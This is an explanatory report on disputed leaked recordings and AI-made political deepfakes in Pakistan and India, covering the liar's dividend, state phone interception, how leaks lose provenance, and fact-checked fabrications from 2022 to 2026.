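# Leaked recordings and claims of AI fabrication in Pakistani and Indian politics

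## What a disputed recording is, and the politics around it

A disputed recording is an audio or video file that someone offers as evidence of what a person said or did, and that the person or an ally calls false. Such recordings are familiar in Pakistani and Indian politics. Many are audio only, and capture a phone call or a conversation in a room where one party knew about the recorder.

In an invented example, a ninety-second clip appears on WhatsApp ten days before a state election. A voice very like a minister's tells a contractor how much to pay and through whom. Nobody knows who recorded it, and the account that first posted it has posted nothing else. By evening, the minister says somebody made the voice with AI, and the opposition accuses the minister of lying.

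A listener can learn almost nothing from the denial, because a minister who took the money and one who never met the contractor would both issue it. Whether the recording is real is a separate question from whether the speaker acknowledges it, so there are four possible cases.

| | The speaker admits it | The speaker denies it |
|---|---|---|
| **Real** | The argument moves on to what the words meant and what should follow. | A guilty speaker may escape. |
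| **Fake** | Rare: a party may use an authorised copy of its leader's voice, or a speaker may misremember. | The speaker is telling the truth, and the public may not believe it. |

The difficult cases are those in which the speaker denies the recording. Proving that a denied recording is real requires the original file, the device, a witness who was there, and a chain of custody, meaning a documented record of everyone who has held the evidence. This proof can take a year to assemble and still be useful, since a court can act on it late. But leakers have good reasons to hide this evidence, because many of them broke a law to get the recording or fear the person on it.

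A fake that the public believes has to be exposed quickly, because a laboratory report that clears a minister three months after a vote comes too late to affect the result. Chesney and Citron (2019), two American legal scholars, open their article *Deep Fakes* with a case that went comparatively well. A survivor of the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, had torn up a shooting target for a magazine video, and somebody circulated a fake picture in which the torn sheet was the US Constitution. Many people believed it, but the genuine picture was already public, so fact-checkers could compare the two. Journalists were also watching the story closely, and the fakery was crude. A fabricated private phone call has no original to compare it with, so the victim has to prove that the call never took place. Chesney and Citron foresee services that would log a customer's whole life to provide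 an alibi against such fakes, and they consider the loss of privacy a serious harm in itself.

The two remedies also conflict. Teaching voters to distrust leaked clips protects ministers from faked recordings, but it also makes it easier for a minister who took money to dismiss a real one as fake.

### Ways a recording can mislead

"Fake" covers a good many different things, and some of them need no AI.

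| Kind | What the maker does |
|---|---|
| False caption | Leaves the recording alone and misstates who is speaking, when, or where |
| Selective cut | Removes the words before or after, so that true words take on another meaning |
| Splice | Joins pieces recorded at different times or places and presents them as one |
| Impersonation | Has a human mimic speak as the person |
| Voice clone | Trains a synthetic voice on samples of the person and has it speak new words |
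| Lip-sync | Keeps a real video and redraws the mouth to fit other audio |
| Face swap | Puts the person's face on somebody else's body |
| Full synthesis | Generates the whole scene, with no original underneath |

A deepfake is a recording in which AI has generated or replaced a person's voice, face or words. Deepfakes include voice clones, lip-syncs, face swaps and full synthesis. "Doctored recording" is a broader term for any recording that somebody changed after it was made, even by cutting tape with a razor blade. Neither term covers a false caption or a good mimic, which leave no edit in the file to find.

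So the minister is making quite a narrow claim by saying "AI", and a laboratory can refute it without settling much about whether the recording is genuine. An examiner who finds no trace of synthesis has not ruled out a splice, and even an unbroken recording could be of a mimic. An edited recording can also contain real speech. A leaker may cut an hour's conversation down to ninety seconds, or remove their own voice to stay hidden, and the words that remain may be exactly what the minister said. Such a clip is doctored but still damning, so each side can point to something true about it.

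Voice cloning once resembled splicing. Chesney and Citron describe older speech synthesis software that recombined fragments from a large store of recorded sound into new sentences. The newer method uses a neural network, a program that adjusts itself on examples until its output resembles them. Researchers at the University of Washington used one to alter video of Barack Obama so that he appeared to say things he hadn't, and they chose him partly because there was so much footage to train on. In the technology's first years, a New York Times reporter got a semi-realistic result by giving a free face-swapping program 1,861 pictures of the reporter's own face and 1,023 of the actor Chris Pratt. Politicians were convenient subjects then and still are, because every rally and interview provides more samples.

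### The liar's dividend

Most of the harms described in *Deep Fakes* come from people believing in events that never happened, but Chesney and Citron treat one harm as different in kind because it comes from denial. A person caught on a genuine recording can call it a deepfake, and this works better the more the public has heard about deepfakes. They named this benefit the liar's dividend, and wrote that it "flows, perversely, in proportion to success in educating the public." They also mention a riskier tactic, in which the accused produces an altered recording to contradict the genuine one.

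The dividend grows as voters come to believe that more leaked clips are fake. Suppose they think one clip in a hundred is fake. The minister's denial barely moves them. If several years of news about voice cloning raise their estimate to thirty in a hundred, the same denial leaves real doubt. These voters are reasoning correctly from what they know, which makes the problem hard to fix by telling people to think more carefully.

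The term "liar's dividend" applies only when the recording is genuine, so anyone who accuses a politician of benefiting from it while the clip is still in dispute is assuming that the clip is genuine. Someone other than the person heard on a clip may also call it fake. In October 2026 the BJP, India's ruling party, called a clip about an alleged payout in Maharashtra an AI fabrication, according to Hindustan Times' *BJP alleges Sanjay Raut faked AI audio on ₹500 crore payout* (2026). The activist Manoj Jarange called the same clip genuine, according to Mid-Day's *Maharashtra* (2026).

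Chesney and Citron made their prediction with American politics in mind, and researchers have since tested it in experiments. It may not apply as well in Pakistan. In *The Politics of Exposure*, a study of audio leaks in Pakistan since 2022, Qazi (2025) describes a widespread presumption that leaked audio is true, with opinion hardening well before anybody establishes the facts. If this is right, fakes that people believe are a larger danger in Pakistan than the liar's dividend. Both dangers could still be large if people presume that leaks about their opponents are true and doubt leaks about their own side. Chesney and Citron expect something similar, because they think knowing about deepfakes will give people a convenient reason to reject whatever they would rather not believe.

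When listeners can't judge a recording for themselves, it matters a great deal who has the authority to judge it. In Pakistan and India, police forces, state laboratories, courts and intelligence agencies have that authority, and the parties disagree about whose side these institutions are on.

### Pakistan: two parties and an army

Generals have ruled Pakistan directly for about three decades, after coups in 1958, 1977 and 1999. Between those periods the army has strongly influenced civilian politics, and no prime minister has completed a full five-year term. The army also runs the country's most powerful intelligence agency, Inter-Services Intelligence. When a private call leaks, many Pakistanis therefore suspect the state first. Civilian governments have come under suspicion too. When Pakistan's president dismissed Prime Minister Benazir Bhutto in 1996, one of his grounds, as Qazi recounts,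 was that her government had ordered taps on the phones of judges, party leaders and senior officers.

Two parties matter most for the recordings of the past few years. The Pakistan Muslim League (Nawaz), or PML-N, is the party of the Sharif family, including Nawaz Sharif, who has been prime minister three times. The Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf, or PTI, is the party of Imran Khan, the former cricket captain, who became prime minister in 2018. Khan's critics said then that the army had helped him take office, and Khan later said that it had helped to remove him. The army denies taking sides.

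Khan lost power in a parliamentary no-confidence vote in April 2022, and Nawaz Sharif's brother Shehbaz replaced him. Khan has been in prison since 5 August 2023, according to Pakistan Link (2026). In November 2026 the Islamabad High Court was hearing appeals by Khan and his wife, Bushra Bibi, against their convictions in a case over £190 million. Courts have suspended or overturned all but one of his convictions, with appeals pending, according to Reuters' *Former Pakistan PM Imran Khan back in jail after medical treatment* (2026). Khan denies wrongdoing and says the charges are political, which the government denies. In October 2026 PTI supporters demanding Khan's release clashed with security forces in the north-western province of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa.

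Most listeners have therefore chosen a side before they hear a leaked tape. A PTI supporter who hears a party leader on an intercepted call can complain both that the agencies recorded it and, separately, that they may have altered it. The first complaint implies that the call took place.

### India: parties, states and the centre

The Bharatiya Janata Party, or BJP, is a Hindu-nationalist party that has governed India since 2014 under Prime Minister Narendra Modi. The Indian National Congress, which led the country for most of its first half-century, is the main national opposition. The Aam Aadmi Party, or AAP, grew out of an anti-corruption movement in 2012. It won the state of Punjab in 2022 and governed Delhi for ten years until the BJP defeated it in 2025. The Trinamool Congress in West Bengal, the DMK in Tamil Nadu, and Shiv Sena in Maharashtra are regional parties, each strong mostly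 in one state. Shiv Sena split in 2022 into a faction allied with the BJP and a faction opposed to it.

India's constitution makes policing a state responsibility, so each state government controls its own police. The states also run Forensic Science Laboratories (FSLs), which examine evidence. The national government, which Indians usually call "the centre", has its own detective agency, the Central Bureau of Investigation, and its own Central Forensic Science Laboratories (CFSLs). In Delhi, however, the police answer to the national home ministry whoever governs the city, so AAP did not control them during the decade it ran Delhi.

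A recording that embarrasses a state's chief minister may go to a laboratory under the chief minister's government, or to one under the government of the party trying to unseat them. If the same party runs both governments, the opposition has no official laboratory it trusts. This gives the losing side an argument against almost any result, though it doesn't show that any particular examiner is biased.

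### How democratic the two countries are

Researchers who call a democracy fragile usually mean that it still holds elections, which opponents can sometimes win, but that its courts, police and press can't be relied on to resist whoever is in power. The most detailed attempt to measure this comes from V-Dem, a project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden that draws on the judgments of more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections and the freedoms around them with civil liberties, the rule of law and checks on the executive.

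*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) ranks India 105th of 179 countries for 2025, with a score of 0.26, and Pakistan 117th, with 0.18. Denmark ranks first, with 0.88. India's and Pakistan's scores each have a standard deviation of about 0.03, so India's lead over Pakistan is fairly reliable, but their exact ranks are uncertain. Both countries' scores are still falling. India's has fallen from about 0.57 in 2008, while Pakistan's began to fall soon after a period of improvement.

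V-Dem also sorts countries into four types. It classes both India and Pakistan as electoral autocracies, meaning that they hold multiparty elections but fall short on freedom of expression, freedom of association or the fairness of the vote. Under this scheme, neither country counts as a democracy, even a "fragile democracy". One passage in the report mistakenly says that India has been an electoral democracy since 2017. The report's own table of regimes lists India as an electoral autocracy, and The Wire, an Indian news site, reports that V-Dem moved India into that category in 2017.

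Many Indians reject the label. *Assembly Elections 2026*, from the Indian news magazine Open, calls it one-sided and questions the practice of sorting countries into rigid categories. Nord and colleagues at V-Dem concede that typologies lose nuance and can misplace countries near a boundary, and V-Dem's steering committee endorses the main indices but not the four types. This doesn't help India's case much, because its scores fall outside the range where V-Dem considers the classification doubtful. An objection to the experts' judgments would be more fundamental, because everything else depends on them.

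The part of V-Dem's index most relevant to a disputed recording measures civil liberties, the rule of law, and the power of courts and parliament to check a government. India scores 0.58 on it and Pakistan 0.42. India's score for elections and the freedoms around them is much lower, at 0.38, and Pakistan's is 0.30. Based on V-Dem's scores, an Indian politician who disputes a tape is somewhat more likely to get an independent hearing than a Pakistani one, though the margins of error on these component scores are wide.

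## How recordings are made, leaked and spread

A leaked clip can start a political dispute only after someone has recorded, stored and released it and others have spread it. A different person or group may take each step, months apart. An intelligence officer could record a call, a colleague could copy the file, a stranger could post it and a rival party could publicize it. Usually only the rival party acts in public, and it may know nothing about how the recording was made.

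### Capturing the sound

The method of capture largely decides who could later confirm that a recording is genuine.

| Method | Who records | Who holds the original | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tapping a call or bugging a room | An outsider, often illegally | The eavesdropper | The eavesdropper, by admitting to the tap |
| Covert filming | Someone at the meeting, such as a journalist | That person | That person, by testifying about the meeting |
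| Forwarding a voice note | The speaker | The speaker and everyone in the chat group | Any member of the group |

A voice note is a short spoken message that the speaker records and sends on purpose, usually on WhatsApp. If thirty party workers received one in a closed group, each has a copy and knows when it arrived, so the speaker can't easily deny sending it to them. The public gets only a forwarded copy and has to take somebody's word that the message was ever in the group.

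Spyware has made bugging easier because it can turn the target's own phone into a listening device. Pegasus, an Israeli program sold to governments, can record sound without the owner clicking on anything, as Qazi explains. In 2021, journalists revealed a leaked list of possible Pegasus targets. It included thousands of Indians, among them ministers and opposition politicians, as well as one of Imran Khan's phone numbers. A number's presence on the list didn't prove that anyone had hacked the phone.

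### The leaks from the prime minister's office, 2022

On Saturday 24 September 2022, a recording of Shehbaz Sharif, who had been prime minister for five months, appeared on Pakistani social media. In it, he and an official discussed whether the government could help import Indian machinery for a power project. The project mattered to the son-in-law of Maryam Nawaz, Sharif's niece and a PML-N vice-president. More clips followed on Sunday. The newspaper Dawn reported that in one, a speaker thought to be Maryam Nawaz complained that the finance minister, Miftah Ismail, "doesn't know what he is doing." Others concerned the resignations of PTI members of parliament and the possible return to Pakistan of Pervez Musharraf, the former military ruler.

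An anonymous seller had already posted the clips on Breached, a forum where hackers trade stolen data, as samples of a larger collection. *Prime Minister Office Conversations Leaked* (2022), a post on the technology blog TechProlonged, gives the seller's username as indishell and dates the samples to 3 September, while users quoted in Dawn put the original post in August. So the clips were on the forum for about three weeks, perhaps longer, with little public notice. They became national news once they reached ordinary social media, where several PTI leaders shared them.

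The seller claimed to have 8 gigabytes of audio in more than 100 files. Reports of the price differ tenfold. Dawn quoted a tweet in which the PTI leader Fawad Chaudhry put it at $345,000, but Lokmat Times' *Pakistan PM's 100 hours-long conversation up for grabs on dark web* (2022) reported his figure as $3.5 million. Dawn also mentions a minimum bid of around 180 bitcoin, which was worth about $3.4 million at that week's price of roughly $19,000 per bitcoin, so the lower figure looks like a misplaced decimal point. Most accounts put the collection at about 100 hours, though The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, gave 140. Dawn couldn't verify the seller's claims about what else was in it.

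If the claims were roughly right, the files averaged about an hour each. The public heard much shorter clips, so somebody had chosen which parts to release.

The next target was Imran Khan. On 28 September, The Friday Times (2022) reported a clip in which a voice attributed to Khan talked to his principal secretary about a "cypher", a secret diplomatic cable from Pakistan's ambassador in Washington. Khan had used the cable to argue that the United States was behind his removal, which Washington denies. *Mystery Around Audio Leaks from Pakistan PM's Office Deepens* (Gul, 2022) quotes the voice as saying, "We only have to play it up. We don't have to name America." Khan was still prime minister at the time of the conversation. So, if the clip is genuine, then regardless of what the seller said, somebody recorded it before Khan lost office in April and kept it for more than five months.

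Sharif's side did not call the tapes fake. Marriyum Aurangzeb, the information minister, said they were proof that nothing illegal had happened. Rana Sanaullah, the interior minister, advised against taking them too seriously "since this is so common." Within days the government replaced Ismail as finance minister, as the voices on the tapes had discussed. His replacement is weak evidence by itself that the tapes were real, since a forger could have guessed that an unpopular minister would go, but it is consistent with the government's failure to deny that they were.

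In a tweet on 10 October, Khan called many of the clips "edited/doctored" and demanded to know which intelligence agency had bugged the office and who was leaking the recordings. Both complaints could be true, but he didn't say in the tweet which clips were altered or how, so nobody could check the claim of editing.

#### Hacked or bugged?

Pakistanis argued over whether somebody had hacked the prime minister's office or bugged it, but both could be true. Dawn described the recordings as informal conversations in the office rather than phone calls, so a phone tap wouldn't account for them. There had to be a microphone in the room, either in a hidden device or in a phone infected with spyware. A hacker might have planted the spyware, or might have stolen and released an archive that somebody else had already built up. In the second case, the more serious question is who made the recordings.

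Accounts differed over who was responsible. Some reports linked the seller to earlier cyberattacks on behalf of India. PTI alleged that Sharif's coalition had leaked the clips, which is hard to reconcile with the first few, since they embarrassed Sharif. Army officials denied any role, and a senior military official told Dawn that the Intelligence Bureau (IB), a civilian agency, was responsible for the office's security. According to ThePrint's *Pak Intelligence Bureau to probe PMO audio leaks*, the government ordered the IB to investigate the leaks, which may have resulted from the agency's own failure.

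Sharif called the leaks a "very serious lapse" on 27 September and announced a committee, according to Asia News Network's *‘A serious lapse’: PM Shehbaz to form high-level panel* (2022). The next day, the National Security Committee, in which the prime minister meets the military chiefs, put Sanaullah in charge of the inquiry. It also ordered a cybersecurity review, according to Al Jazeera's *Why is Pakistan investigating several audio leaks from PM office?*. Sanaullah was a strange choice because one of the leaked clips allegedly included his voice. Khan rejected the inquiry as partisan. By 10 October, officials had shared nothing about its progress. Three days later, another clip of Sharif appeared, which lasted 39 seconds and dealt with who should get government posts, The Standard (2022) reported.

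### Pakistan's interception system

A state can capture phone calls more easily than conversations in a room. In 2024, telecom companies told the Islamabad High Court how phone interception works in Pakistan, during a case that Bushra Bibi and the son of a former chief justice had brought over leaked calls. Qazi describes the companies' evidence in detail.

The regulator, the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority, required each company to pay for, import and install equipment called the Lawful Intercept Management System, or LIMS. The companies put it in a designated surveillance centre for use by unnamed "designated agencies". An officer there enters a number that identifies a customer's phone or SIM card. The system then automatically sends that customer's text messages and call records to a monitoring centre. A second server copies and stores the contents of calls and internet traffic.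 WhatsApp messages and calls arrive encrypted, and the system can't decrypt them by itself.

Each company had to make it possible to monitor up to 2 per cent of its customers. Pakistan has nearly 200 million mobile subscriptions, so the total capacity is about four million people. The agencies could be monitoring far fewer. The companies couldn't say how many, because they couldn't see whom an agency had selected once they had handed over access.

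The legal authority for all this was weak. Section 54 of the Pakistan Telecommunication (Re-organization) Act, 1996 lets the government authorise any person to intercept calls for national security or "in the apprehension of any offence." A 2013 law requires a warrant from a High Court judge and covers only terrorism-related offences. No agency had ever obtained such a warrant. The government told the court that it had authorised nobody under any law, and the regulator claimed that the equipment sat idle. If these statements were true, the companies had paid for a system that no one was entitled to use. They are hard to believe, partly because the ISI and the IB had admitted to the Supreme Court in 2015 that they tapped thousands of phones, according to press reports that the judge raised in court.

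The government then provided the missing authority on 8 July 2024, when it used Section 54 to let officers chosen by the ISI intercept calls and messages. In August the Supreme Court suspended the High Court order that had restricted the system.

Amnesty International's *Shadows of Control*, published in September 2025, traces the interception technology to Utimaco, a German company, and the monitoring centre, where officers go through the intercepted material, to Datafusion, a company in the United Arab Emirates. It also describes a separate national firewall that inspects and blocks internet traffic, built with technology from the Chinese company Geedge Networks. The firewall is mainly used for censorship and has less to do with leaked calls.

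Pakistan's agencies have had the means to record politicians' ordinary phone calls, but this doesn't prove that they recorded any particular call. According to Qazi, the court case produced no conclusive finding that the state was complicit in the leaks. Either person on a call can also record it, as a Supreme Court judge pointed out, and the recordings from the prime minister's office weren't of phone calls. The ISI told the High Court that it lacked the capacity even to find out who had posted the clips.

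### The leaks continue

More recordings of politicians, military officials and judges appeared just before the February 2024 election. The people recorded refuted many of them or stayed silent, according to Global Voices' *Pakistan's intelligence agencies gain legal cover for surveillance* (2024). In 2026, leaks have come from inside PTI as well as from unknown eavesdroppers.

In August 2026 the television channel ARY News reported that PTI leaders had traded heated remarks over allegations of corruption in a party WhatsApp group (Mallick, 2026, *PTI leaders clash in WhatsApp group over party matters*). One unhappy member of a group can leak this kind of material by forwarding it, without an interception system.

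On 9 October an audio message attributed to Ali Amin Gandapur, a former PTI chief minister of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, surfaced after remarks by Sohail Afridi, the current chief minister, who is also from PTI. Daily Pakistan's *Gandapur warns Sohail Afridi in leaked audio, threatens to expose him* (2026) treats the voice as Gandapur's in its headline, but its first line describes the message only as "attributed to" him. It is unclear whether Gandapur accepts the message as his. According to Express News' *علی امین گنڈاپور کے خلاف آڈیو لیک کیس کی سماعت* (2026), he also faces a court case over a leaked audio recording, which a judge adjourned that month until 27 November.

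On 8 June, during deadly unrest in the town of Rawalakot, a recording of a call appeared online and spread. The two voices were attributed to Shaukat Nawaz Mir and Khawaja Mehran, leaders of the Joint Awami Action Committee (JAAC), a protest alliance in Pakistan-administered Kashmir that the authorities have banned. Talal Chaudhry, the state minister for the interior, shared the recording on social media and said it deserved an impartial investigation.

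Two television channels presented the call very differently. ARY's *JAAC leaders audio leak* (Mallick, 2026) called it an "alleged recording" and noted that the authorities hadn't independently verified it. It reported that the voice attributed to Mir said the group could not achieve its further objectives without a large confrontation in Rawalakot. The next day, Dunya News' *Leaked audio call exposes banned JAAC's plan of violence* (2026) treated the voices as identified and the plot as proved. It added that the speakers had said dead bodies would serve their purpose, which ARY had not reported, and cited unnamed experts on the group's "nefarious intentions." Both channels embedded the same post from X, so the second story wasn't independent confirmation of the first. Neither story included a response from Mir or Mehran.

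Dunya ran another story on 9 June, *Alleged nexus between Fitna al-Khawarij, RAW, and banned JAAC exposed*, about recordings that allegedly revealed a plan to sabotage local elections. It linked JAAC to India's foreign intelligence agency and to the Pakistani Taliban, whom the state calls Fitna al-Khawarij. In November, Express News reported on another leaked audio from Rawalakot, which Mehmood (2026), in *راولاکوٹ؛ بچی کی ہلاکت پر اداروں کیخلاف پروپیگنڈا*, presented as exposing propaganda against state institutions over the death of a girl. In all these Rawalakot stories, the recordings supported the state's account of the unrest.

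### Stings and phone taps in India

Indian journalists have long run stings, in which a reporter with a hidden camera offers a politician a bribe. In the best-known case, in 2001, reporters from the news site Tehelka posed as agents of an invented arms company and filmed Bangaru Laxman, then president of the BJP, accepting 100,000 rupees. Laxman resigned, and in 2012 a Delhi court convicted him of corruption. An obvious weakness of stings is that the reporter creates the temptation and decides what to broadcast. But Tehelka's reporters had been in the room, held the original tapes and were willing to put their names to the story. Nobody has vouched in this way for the recordings from the Pakistani prime minister's office.

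State governments in India can also tap phones, through police authorised by the state's home secretary. Opposition parties regularly accuse the party in power of using this against them. In July 2020, Rajasthan's Congress chief minister, Ashok Gehlot, faced a revolt in his own party. Audio clips circulated in which voices attributed to Gajendra Singh Shekhawat, a BJP minister in the national government, and to a Congress legislator discussed bringing Gehlot down. Shekhawat denied that the voice was his.

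Rajasthan's police, who answered to Gehlot, investigated the alleged plot. Delhi's police, who answer to the BJP-led centre, later opened a case on Shekhawat's complaint about illegal tapping. Gehlot's government denied tapping legislators' phones.

Lokesh Sharma, an aide to Gehlot, sent the clips to journalists and at first said he had found them on social media. In April 2024, after Gehlot had lost power and the two men had fallen out, Sharma said instead that Gehlot had given him the clips on a pen drive. This is an allegation from a former ally with a grievance, and it doesn't establish who recorded the calls. But Sharma's conflicting accounts show that a source's claim to have found a clip on social media is weak evidence of where it came from.

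### What happens to the evidence

A recording's provenance is its known history: who made it, on what device, and how it reached the public. Leakers often destroy this history deliberately. To stay hidden, they can play an intercepted call through a loudspeaker and record it on a second phone. The new file's date and device name may be accurate, but they describe the second recording. Leakers can also post from a new account and let others share the clip. Qazi writes that a clip can go viral within hours, making the original uploader very hard to identify.

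Ordinary sharing unintentionally damages a recording further. A phone usually saves some metadata with the sound, such as the time of recording and the software that made the file. Messaging apps and social networks remove much of this when a user uploads a clip. Many also compress the sound again to save space, which discards fine detail and adds traces of the compression. Forwarding a message inside one app may pass on the same file unchanged, but a clip that goes from WhatsApp to X, then to a television bulletin and back to WhatsApp, has probably been compressed several times. Somebody may also have trimmed it or added subtitles on the way.

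All this makes a forensic examiner's work harder. It also means examiners can't match a copy to its source in the simplest way, by comparing their hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes at all. Two copies of a call can therefore sound identical but have different hashes, so the comparison can't distinguish a re-upload made in good faith from a doctored recording.

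Whoever intercepted a call may still have the complete, dated original recording on a server, but would have to admit to the tap to produce it.

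## AI fabrications that have circulated

Some politicians who call a recording fake are telling the truth. Since late 2023, fact-checkers in Pakistan and India have exposed many AI fabrications of politicians and generals. Most are doctored versions of real public speeches and press conferences, and few resemble leaked phone calls.

### New words over real footage

On 5 October 2026, an X user posted a 33-second clip of Sohail Afridi, the chief minister of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, at a rally in the town of Kohat. In the clip, a voice like Afridi's tells the crowd that the Pakistani Taliban are their "brothers", who came to free them and were met with drone attacks. Geo News' *Fact-check* (2026) reported the next day that the voice was AI-generated. By then the post had 140,000 views.

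The rally and the pictures were real. A clip like this takes four steps to make:

1. Find footage of the person speaking in public.
2. Make a voice clone from samples of the person's speech, and have it read a new script.
3. Lay the cloned voice over the pictures in place of the original sound. Some makers also redraw the mouth to fit.
4. Cut the result down to a minute or so and post it with a caption about what the person supposedly admitted.

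A short clip gives viewers little time to notice that the speaker's lips don't match the audio, and it leaves out the rest of the speech. The Deepfakes Analysis Unit, an Indian project that examines suspicious clips from the public, saw many like this during the 2024 national election. In an article for the World Economic Forum (2024), the unit reported fewer full video deepfakes and more videos with synthetic audio tracks, along with many "cheapfakes", which need only simple editing.

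The method's weakness is that the original footage is usually online. Geo's fact-checkers matched the hand movements of Afridi and the people nearby to a moment in a video on his Facebook page. In the real speech, Afridi said that the state should never have let the Taliban resettle in the province. Anyone could compare the two videos without special software.

Somebody had already done the same to Afridi's speech at a Peshawar rally on 7 December 2025. According to the Pakistani fact-checking organisation Soch Fact Check, Afridi seemed in that fake to accuse the military's spokesman of calling Imran Khan a dog.

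Fabrications can use old footage. On 12 July 2026, Maulana Fazlur Rehman, who leads the religious party JUI-F, made controversial remarks about military personnel. Four days later, a clip appeared to show his son, Asad Mahmood, apologising for them, with a caption describing Rehman's mental health as unstable. The clip had 22,500 views by the time Geo News traced its visuals to November 2024, when Mahmood was talking to reporters about election rigging.

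### Staying close to the real event

Some fakes use a subject the person really spoke about. On 6 January 2026 Aleema Khanum, Imran Khan's sister, told reporters outside his prison that the family didn't send him food from home because they wanted to avoid blame if his health got worse. A fake posted the next day seemed to show her asking why the family would poison Khan when the party would come to them anyway after he was gone. The post had more than 30,000 views when Geo News checked it against the original video on PTI's YouTube channel. The fake might well have seemed familiar to viewers who half-remembered her real remarks.

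In February 2026 Pakistan dropped its plan to boycott a World Cup match against India, and Rajeev Shukla, a Congress member of parliament and vice-president of India's cricket board, praised the International Cricket Council for its part in the talks. A doctored clip kept his welcome of the outcome but had him add that the council had acted on India's repeated requests, so India seemed to have begged for the match. The Tribune reports that the Pakistani channel ARY News showed the clip on a programme hosted by Shoaib Malik, a former Pakistan captain. Shukla denounced it on 11 February, and BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, found his original remarks. In *India-Pak Match*, Alphonso (2026) exposed a similar fake from the same week, in which the Congress politician Shashi Tharoor seemed to praise Pakistan's diplomacy.

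A fake clip that spread on 23 and 24 August 2026 appeared to show Khawaja Asif, Pakistan's defence minister, praising India's progress and saying that Pakistan had lost control of the province of Balochistan. Soch Fact Check traced the visuals to a speech on 16 August about a medical project in the city of Sialkot. A day after the first clip, a second fake clip appeared to show Asif telling reporters that the words were his and that he stood by them.

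In the second clip, Asif couldn't have been answering a question about the first fake, because news channels had published the footage on 20 August, before that fake began to spread. In the original, he was saying that the opposition had a right to protest. The second clip could mislead people because a speaker's own admission is normally good evidence that a recording is real. Deepfake detectors gave mixed results on both clips, so the original footage was especially useful.

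Pakistan's information ministry also called the first clip fake, though it would have had reason to do so even if the clip were real. Anika K (2026) reached the same conclusion in *AI-Altered Videos of Pakistan's Defence Minister Being Shared as Real*, written for The Quint, an Indian news site with no obvious motive to protect a Pakistani minister.

### The election boycott that PTI never called

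On 7 February 2024, the day before Pakistan's general election, an audio message in Imran Khan's voice announced that PTI was boycotting the vote. It mentioned real grievances, including the arrests of party workers and the loss of PTI's election symbol. One X post sharing the audio reached 172,200 views, according to Soch Fact Check.

Fake boycott videos of other PTI figures spread at about the same time. One, of national assembly candidate Raja Basharat, had nearly 130,000 views, according to *Fractious Pakistan Election Fertile Ground For Disinformation*, an AFP report published by NDTV. Soch Fact Check found that in the original video, Basharat was asking people to vote for him. Others showed Yasmin Rashid, a PTI leader in custody, and Sher Afzal Marwat, a senior vice-president of the party, whose video Goel (2024) examined. Samaa TV reported another of Khan's legal spokesman. PTI's opponents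 were targets too, though the video of Nawaz Sharif didn't use AI. A TikTok user reposted footage from 2007, when Sharif had promised to boycott an election, as if it were new.

The boycott announcement was certainly false. PTI denied it the same day, and Khan's X account released a video, recorded before his arrest, in which he urged people to vote. It is less certain that AI produced the voice in the audio message, because a good mimic could have recorded it. Soch couldn't test the clip independently and called it "likely" AI-generated. Hazel Gandhi (2024), in *AI Voice Clone Of Imran Khan Falsely Claims He Is Boycotting Polls*, reports a detector score of only 59 per cent.

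Khan couldn't record a new denial from prison. The authorities also blocked mobile phone and data services during voting hours, citing security, which would have made it hard for voters to check the message on their way to the polls. Independents loyal to Khan still won more seats than any party, so the fake boycott messages didn't destroy PTI's vote, but they could have kept some supporters at home.

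### False confessions after the May 2025 conflict

On 7 May 2025, India launched strikes on Pakistan in retaliation for an attack that had killed 26 people in Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. The next day, a clip spread that appeared to show Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, the Pakistani military's spokesman, confirming the loss of two JF-17 fighter jets. In it, Chaudhry called the fighting "Operation Sindoor", India's name for it, which a Pakistani general would be unlikely to use.

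Alt News, another Indian fact-checking site, traced the footage to a press conference on 27 December 2024, where the same journalists sat in the same order, in the same clothes. By then several Indian newsrooms had treated the confession as real. News18 Bangla broadcast part of the clip, and the Times of India, The Statesman and the Free Press Journal published stories about it. The Times of India later rewrote its story, and the other three took theirs down. The Express Tribune's *FACT CHECK*, from Pakistan, also judged the clip fake but thought the footage came from a news conference that same week. Alt News' account of the source is better supported because it matched the seating.

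Fake clips of Indian commanders have also circulated. In one that Dawn checked, which had 59,600 views, India's army chief seemed to admit losing four Rafale jets. The opening matched his real speech, and the signs of manipulation began about 28 seconds in. Dawn also reported that a former Pakistani provincial minister shared a second fake, in which India had lost six jets and 250 soldiers. It had 140,700 views. Chowdhury (2025) reports in *Video Of CDS Gen Anil Chauhan Admitting 7 Jet Losses To Pakistan* that in July 2025 somebody inserted an AI-generated segment into a speech by General Anil Chauhan, India's chief of defence staff.

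Exposing these clips settled nothing about how many aircraft either side had lost. A fake confession can describe something that really happened.

Suspected fabrications about the conflict were still appearing in December 2025. On 23 December an X user posted a clip in which Field Marshal Asim Munir, the head of Pakistan's military, seemed to say that the army had made fools of Pakistanis over the war and had itself been terrified. The video came from Munir's speech to a conference of religious scholars in Islamabad that month. Soch Fact Check found nothing like those words in the original footage and concluded that the audio was "likely" a deepfake.

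Soch's acoustic analysis is weaker support. Its sound engineer used a genuine recording for comparison that, judging by its title, appears to come from a different event, a convention for overseas Pakistanis. Some of the differences could therefore be due to a different room and microphone.

### Voice notes with no original

On 19 November 2024, the day before Maharashtra's state assembly election, a retired police officer accused two opposition politicians, Supriya Sule and Nana Patole, of using bitcoin from a 2018 fraud case to pay for their campaign. Sule was a member of parliament from a regional party, and Patole was the state leader of Congress. The BJP then posted four voice notes as proof. In them, voices like Sule's and Patole's asked for cash in exchange for bitcoin and promised that there would be no investigation, according to Newslaundry's *BJP posts fake AI audio clips of Sule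 and Patole* (2024). A BJP spokesman held a press conference about the notes on the morning of the vote.

BOOM tested four viral audio clips with a deepfake detector and found substantial evidence of AI in three of them. The fourth, at five seconds, was too short for a useful result. *Viral audio clips suspected to be AI-generated* (Alam, 2024) reported that several other tools had flagged three of the clips. Sule denied all the allegations and complained to the Election Commission and the cybercrime police. When Scroll published *BJP shared AI-generated audio clips targeting Opposition leaders in Maharashtra*, the BJP had not responded to the accusation that it had created and shared fakes.

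The evidence here is good but weaker than for Afridi's speech, because a private voice note has no public original. BOOM had to rely on software and on comparing the voices with known recordings. The three longer notes are probably AI fabrications. It is unclear who made them, and the BJP could have posted them without knowing they were fake. Its alliance won about four-fifths of the seats, too large a margin for four voice notes to explain.

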